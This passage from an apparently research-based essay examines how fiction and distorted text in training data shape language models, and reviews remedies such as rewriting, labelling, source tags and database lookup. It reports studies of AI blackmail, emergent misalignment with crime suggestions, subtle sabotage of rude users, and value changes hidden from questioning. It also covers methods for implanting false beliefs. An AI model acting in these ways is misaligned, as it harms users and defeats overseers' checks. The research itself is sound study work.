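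Researchers could test this directly by removing fiction about AI from a corpus, leaving the technical writing in, and running the blackmail scenario on a model trained on what remains. They could also give the same emails to a human character who is about to lose a job. If that character blackmails Kyle just as often, stories about AI are probably not the main cause.

### Quotations from disreputable characters

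Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can also make it behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside OpenAI's models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

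The researchers used a program called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. They selected 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become more active after the bad training. They then strengthened each one to see what it did, and kept the ten that most affected misconduct.

The most powerful of the ten features, the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the badly trained models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, and four respond to some form of fiction or narration.

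This is good evidence that the feature helps to produce the misconduct, but weaker evidence that the quotations are to blame. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. But they didn't train a model without the quotations. The quotations come from web pages, so the speakers may be real people in news reports as well as invented villains. A model may also need a feature like this to recognise villainy, so removing every villain from the corpus could make good conduct harder to teach.

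A badly trained model may not simply be playing a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard, and answered a questionnaire about moral values. None of the eight characters' answers followed the same pattern as those of models trained on insecure computer code. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory that badly trained models are playing villains, though eight characters can't represent every villain in the training data.

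### From AI characters to human ones

*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers the most direct evidence that human characters can affect an AI's conduct. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

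In preliminary tests, stories with AI characters didn't have a significantly stronger effect than stories with human characters. This weakens the argument that a model applies to itself only what it learns about AI, and makes it more likely that findings about AI characters also hold for human characters.

The 100 stories are only 1.7% of the total, but every insulted adviser in them responded with sabotage, and the other 5,900 stories had no insults. The training data therefore had no examples of anyone taking an insult well. Responses to insults vary much more in ordinary fiction, so the result doesn't show that rare misconduct there is enough to corrupt a model. The training also presented each story as the assistant's own answer to a request, which resembles post-training more than pretraining. When the researchers instead trained a base model on a mixture closer to ordinary pretraining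 text, characters' habits transferred much less.

Models also copy some characters more than others. In another experiment, helpful and dismissive characters had different harmless quirks, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows. The assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. If this holds for ordinary fiction, a brutal villain may influence an assistant less than a courteous expert who breaks the rules.

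Characters don't have to state their attitudes to influence a model. In some stories, an adviser gave good help with spreadsheets while the narrator's description of their body language suggested that they either enjoyed or disliked the work. When researchers later asked the model to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after the stories about enjoyment, 43% after neutral narration, and 16% after the stories about dislike. A story's framing can therefore affect a model separately from what its characters do or say, which is relevant to fiction that presents a hero's misconduct sympathetically.

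Adding explicit judgements to a corpus can also change a model's conduct. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections on right and wrong into about 10% of a corpus's documents, including all those that a classifier rated as harmful, without changing the original text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the reflections throughout pretraining made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas about AI, such as whether to report faked results from a drug trial. Adding the reflections only at the end didn't have this effect.

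This suggests that a model can learn from a description of misconduct without adopting the misconduct, if the text also judges it. However, the reflections followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's own answers. The marker was an unusually clear sign that the reflections were the assistant's opinions, and a narrator's disapproval in a novel comes without such a sign.

The experiments measure what a model does, not what it believes about how common an act is among people or whether they approve of it. A model's expectations about AI characters are closely linked to its conduct, because a model that expects an AI to deceive may deceive when it plays one. Its expectations about human characters can differ from how it acts. For example, a model could overestimate how often detectives lie and still be honest with users, or it could sabotage rude users while knowing that few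 human advisers would.

These results make screen heroes a greater concern than screen villains. Screen detectives are often skilled, sympathetic and eager to help, and in the American crime series described earlier, they and other good characters rarely faced consequences for misconduct. That lack of consequences is one of the few patterns in fiction nearly as consistent as the sabotage in the 100 stories, so a model may learn it more easily than any single kind of wrongdoing. This is a guess, because nobody has trained a model on those episodes and tested its conduct.

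Any such lesson would also have to survive post-training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing the crews of trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

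## Corrections that have been tested

Developers can correct or label distorted text before a model learns from it, change how much of it the training data contains, or supply better figures when the model answers. Some of these remedies change a model's estimates of how often things happen, while others change the stories it writes or how it acts. Very few tests have used crime series or hospital dramas, so most of the evidence comes from similar problems, such as false news posts and invented facts.

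### Rewriting false claims

During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people, some of whom received only a caution, and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained a small language model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The posts made up less than 2% of this training. The researchers trained three copies of the model on each kind of text and asked each copy 12 questions about the fires. None of the questions contained the false claim.

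| Training text | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Correcting the posts removed most of the false story but none of the numerical errors. Models trained on the corrected posts often gave the number of people police had charged as 14. Models trained on neutral text did best on both measures, at least partly because their output tended to cover other things, such as where the fires were burning.

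The three copies trained on false posts asserted arrests 5, 2 and 8 times, and no other copy did so more than once. The evidence is suggestive rather than strong because there were so few copies. Even if the training text made no difference, all three copies trained on false posts would assert arrests more often than any of the three trained on corrected posts about one time in 20.

Answers also often repeated the misleading story without repeating its number. Of the 15 answers that asserted arrests, only 7 gave the figure 183, while others gave 13 or 133. Tian and Rizoiu then wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" led to false assertions in 7 of 12 answers when the passage gave the correct number, 24, and in 8 of 12 when it gave 183. Passages that described charges led to no false assertions, even when they gave the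 wrong number.

Correcting how often an act appears may therefore leave a false description of it in place. If a crime series presents beatings as good police work, a corpus with fewer beatings would still present the remaining ones that way.

Correcting a model after it has learned something false can be harder. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then on the true ones. The corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but they did poorly in a game where a fixed program used their yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. The program picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. With models that had never learned the false capitals but received the same training on the true ones, it picked the right card 88.4% of the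 time.

The corrected models did much better, scoring 82.7%, when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. An ordinary corpus is more like this case because it contains both crime stories and crime statistics.

Correcting a model's beliefs might also affect its conduct. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that further training on claims a model disbelieves can make it misaligned. It also points out that a model cannot distinguish a true update from a falsehood if both contradict what it has learned. A model that had learned survival rates from hospital dramas could therefore treat the real rate as a falsehood. But the claims in the experiment were false, and one set of training data included instructions never to admit this, so the risk from an honest correction could be much smaller.

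### Labelling text as false or fictional

Labeling a story takes less work than rewriting it and leaves the story intact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether labels stop a model from absorbing false claims. They used 24 claims, ranging from plausible ones (for example, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) to obvious falsehoods about gravity. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written news articles, textbooks and other documents that treated it as true.

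Without labels, the model usually adopted the plausible claims and defended them in arguments. The researchers then labelled every document as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The label weakened belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible claims. A longer label that identified the false parts was no more effective. When asked directly, the model easily recognised that the labelled documents were false, so it had understood the label.

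One approach that did work was to turn the documents into conversations and tell the model to pretend that the false claims were true. After this training, the model didn't believe the claims when the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it learned them as part of a role. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. This is discouraging for novels, because developers usually train models on them as documents.

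The labels in this experiment were blunt denials, and a novelist's name might work better. In a few small experiments described on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored statements that a document was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial, significantly reduced the models' belief in its claims. These tests were informal, but it's plausible that models have learned that a text by a novelist is probably fiction.

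Ordinary fiction also rarely repeats one claim in thousands of documents. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A medical error in one film is therefore less of a concern than a pattern that hundreds of scripts share. Nobody seems to have tested whether labels stop a model from learning a survival rate from many fictional resuscitations.

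Labels can have more effect when a model reads them in a prompt, but the effect varies by model. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models misleading hints and stated how reliable the source was. A Gemma model followed 1.3% of the hints when the stated reliability was 20%, and 58.6% when it was 90%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 7.4% and 9.6%.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models shifted towards an answer even when the prompt said its source was right 0% of the time. They should have shifted away. The two findings for Gemma are compatible, because a hint could raise the probability of a wrong answer from 2% to 10% without changing which answer the model chooses.

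### Tagging documents by source

A model can learn what a tag means if the tag is informative during training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tagged useful documents with random strings of characters. In later training, the models learned more from new text with the same tag. This suggests that a model could learn to rely more on sources that have proved useful, although the experiment used an artificial dataset.

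Developers can apply a similar idea to a whole corpus through metadata conditioning. They put information about each document, such as its website address, before the text, so the model learns to predict the text given its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), the model isn't trained to predict the address itself, and the last 10% of training omits the addresses so that the model also works without them.

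To see why this might help, suppose that 80% of the text about resuscitation comes from dramas in which 70% of patients survive, and 20% comes from medical records in which 25% do. A model that can't tell which source it is continuing should average them:

$$P(\text{survives}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{survives} \mid s) = 0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.61$$

An ideal model would answer 25% if given a tag for medical records. Without the tag, it would still answer 61% unless something else in the question indicated the source. So tagging might let developers or users avoid the distortion, but it doesn't remove it.

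Most of the benefits measured so far are of other kinds. Gao and colleagues found that a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with tags did as well on standard tests as one trained without them on 50% more text. They could also steer the tagged model by adding a web address to the prompt. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly with a trivia website's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Adding Wikipedia's address made toxic text less likely from models trained with or without tags, but the reduction was larger with tags.

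The researchers trained each model only once. Scrambled addresses also worked, so the main benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source. A tag for fiction might therefore work even if the model never learned what the word "fiction" means.

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested a problem closer to separating drama from life. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model that has read about both may give the American answer everywhere. The researchers trained models on news articles with or without tags for the website, country and continent, then asked them the same questions about different countries, always naming the country.

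With 3 billion parameters, the tagged model shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for the untagged model. The gain was smaller in models a third of the size, from 6.0% to 7.8%. The comparison was well controlled, but the improvement was modest, and all four models failed on most pairs.

At least one released model already uses such tags. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes adding tags for content type (such as "book", "paper" or "web"), language, domain and source to make training more efficient. The "book" tag could cover both a detective novel and a criminology textbook, so the other tags would have to distinguish them.

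### Changing the mix of stories

Developers could instead reduce the amount of text that over-represents crime. To correct every frequency this way, they would need a representation ratio for each kind of conduct, including the many that nobody has measured. They would also need to change how often each act appears separately from the others, even though a single story contains many different acts.

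Suppose a corpus records 10,000 acts, 2,000 of them in crime stories, and that in real life 1% of acts are assaults and 3% involve helping an injured stranger.

| | Assaults | Help for an injured stranger | All acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime stories | 400 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Other stories | 80 | 100 | 8,000 |
| Whole corpus | 480 (4.8%) | 300 (3.0%) | 10,000 |
| After removing crime stories | 80 (1.0%) | 100 (1.25%) | 8,000 |

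Removing the crime stories corrects the representation ratio for assaults, lowering it from 4.8 to 1. But it also lowers the ratio for helping strangers from 1 to 0.42, so people in the remaining text help the injured less than half as often as they do in real life.

Keeping some of the crime stories doesn't solve this. If the developers keep a fraction *w* of them, the share of assaults is

$$\frac{80 + 400w}{8{,}000 + 2{,}000w}$$

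which equals 1% only when *w* is 0. The share of acts that help strangers is correct only when *w* is 1. To fix both, the developers would have to edit scenes or add other stories, such as ones in which people help after ordinary accidents.

Changing the mix of training data also doesn't change how the remaining texts portray each act. If developers removed a random half of the crime episodes that Color of Change studied, investigations of misconduct would be about as rare in the remaining episodes.

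No one seems to have tested this remedy directly for human conduct. The closest tests are the experiment that filtered out text about AI, which changed models' conduct, and the one with realistic stories about drug use, which barely improved models' estimates. Removing fiction would also weaken a model's skill with language about people, which Roland and So traced to novels.

Post-training can also change the stories a model writes, but the surplus of women in stories about workers suggests that it can overcorrect.

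### Looking up the figure

If a user wants a number, the simplest way to avoid a wrong one is to give the model the official figure. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) write in *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund paper, that chatbots frequently give "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". In one of their tests, described in Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), the researchers asked a chatbot ten times in the same conversation for the growth rates of seven large economies. In a British trial reported in Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, most chatbots failed a question about the country's gross domestic product in 1973.

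The Fund's own tool uses a language model only to translate a question into a database query. The number comes from the database, so the model can't invent it. The model can still write the wrong query, for example one for survival after cardiac arrests in hospital when the user means arrests at home.

Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, measured how much it helps language models to look up statistics in Data Commons, Google's collection of public data. In one method, a model writes its own figure and a question for the database, and the user sees both the model's figure and the official one. The researchers trained Gemma models to do this with about 400 examples. The share of correct figures rose from 5–17%, depending on the model, to about 58%.

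That is a large improvement in stated frequencies, although the models are now old. The result also shows that access to a database doesn't guarantee the right answer. Data Commons has much less data for most other countries than for the United States. Looking up a figure also won't make the doctors in a model's stories less successful unless the developer or user asks for realistic outcomes.

The supplied figure also has to be right, because a model may accept it without question. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models treat statements in the prompt as facts. The trained models accepted 74–100% of a set of false claims that the original model had rejected, without mentioning that the claims came from the prompt.

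### Teaching values through documents

Correct frequencies don't tell a model how to act, so some researchers write documents that promote a value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried this with concern for animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports in which attention to animal welfare leads to good results. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, then trained both on unrelated conversations.

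A second model graded their answers to 26 questions about animals:

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage of training on documents fell from 36 points to 6 and then to half a point, no longer statistically significant. Most of the loss came in the first 2,500 examples of unrelated training. After that, both models' scores rose, and the model trained on questions and answers caught up. The unrelated training may have made both models better at answering this kind of question, regardless of their concern for animals.

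The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the other model, so its initial advantage doesn't show that documents are a better format. A separate comparison is better evidence that the content mattered. Models trained on documents about animal welfare scored 55.7%, compared with 44.8% for models trained on similar documents about urban density. The animal documents also increased concern for people, and that difference was still significant after further training.

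The rapid fading conflicts with the results of Tice and colleagues, whose documents about well-behaved AI kept their effect through much longer post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters. They added documents to a model that had already been through post-training, while Tice and colleagues started with base models. If the order does matter, values from fiction in the original corpus might last longer than values that developers add later.

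A remedy of this kind can also improve a model's conduct while teaching it unproven claims. The instructions for writing the animal documents, for example, included the claim that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings.

### Telling people what others think

People can also misjudge what others do or approve of, and researchers can correct them by surveying those others and reporting the result. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this with about 500 young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, and 32% of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others.

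With about 250 men in each group, the margin of error on this 9-point difference is around 8 points, so the effect could be small. But it lasted three to five months later, when about 16% of the wives in the corrected group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group.

Corrections about drinking have had much less effect. *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students* (Foxcroft et al., 2015) reviewed 70 trials of programmes that typically told students how much their peers really drank. Online feedback reduced drinking by about one drink a week, from an average of nearly 14, and the review concluded that the programmes had no meaningful benefit.

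The difference makes sense if the Saudi men already wanted to help their wives find work and were held back mainly by what they thought others would say. Students who enjoy drinking have reasons to continue besides what they believe about other students. Correcting a belief about other people should therefore change conduct most when that belief is the main obstacle. Neither set of trials tested beliefs that people got from television, so they don't show how well a correction would work on beliefs formed over years of watching crime drama.
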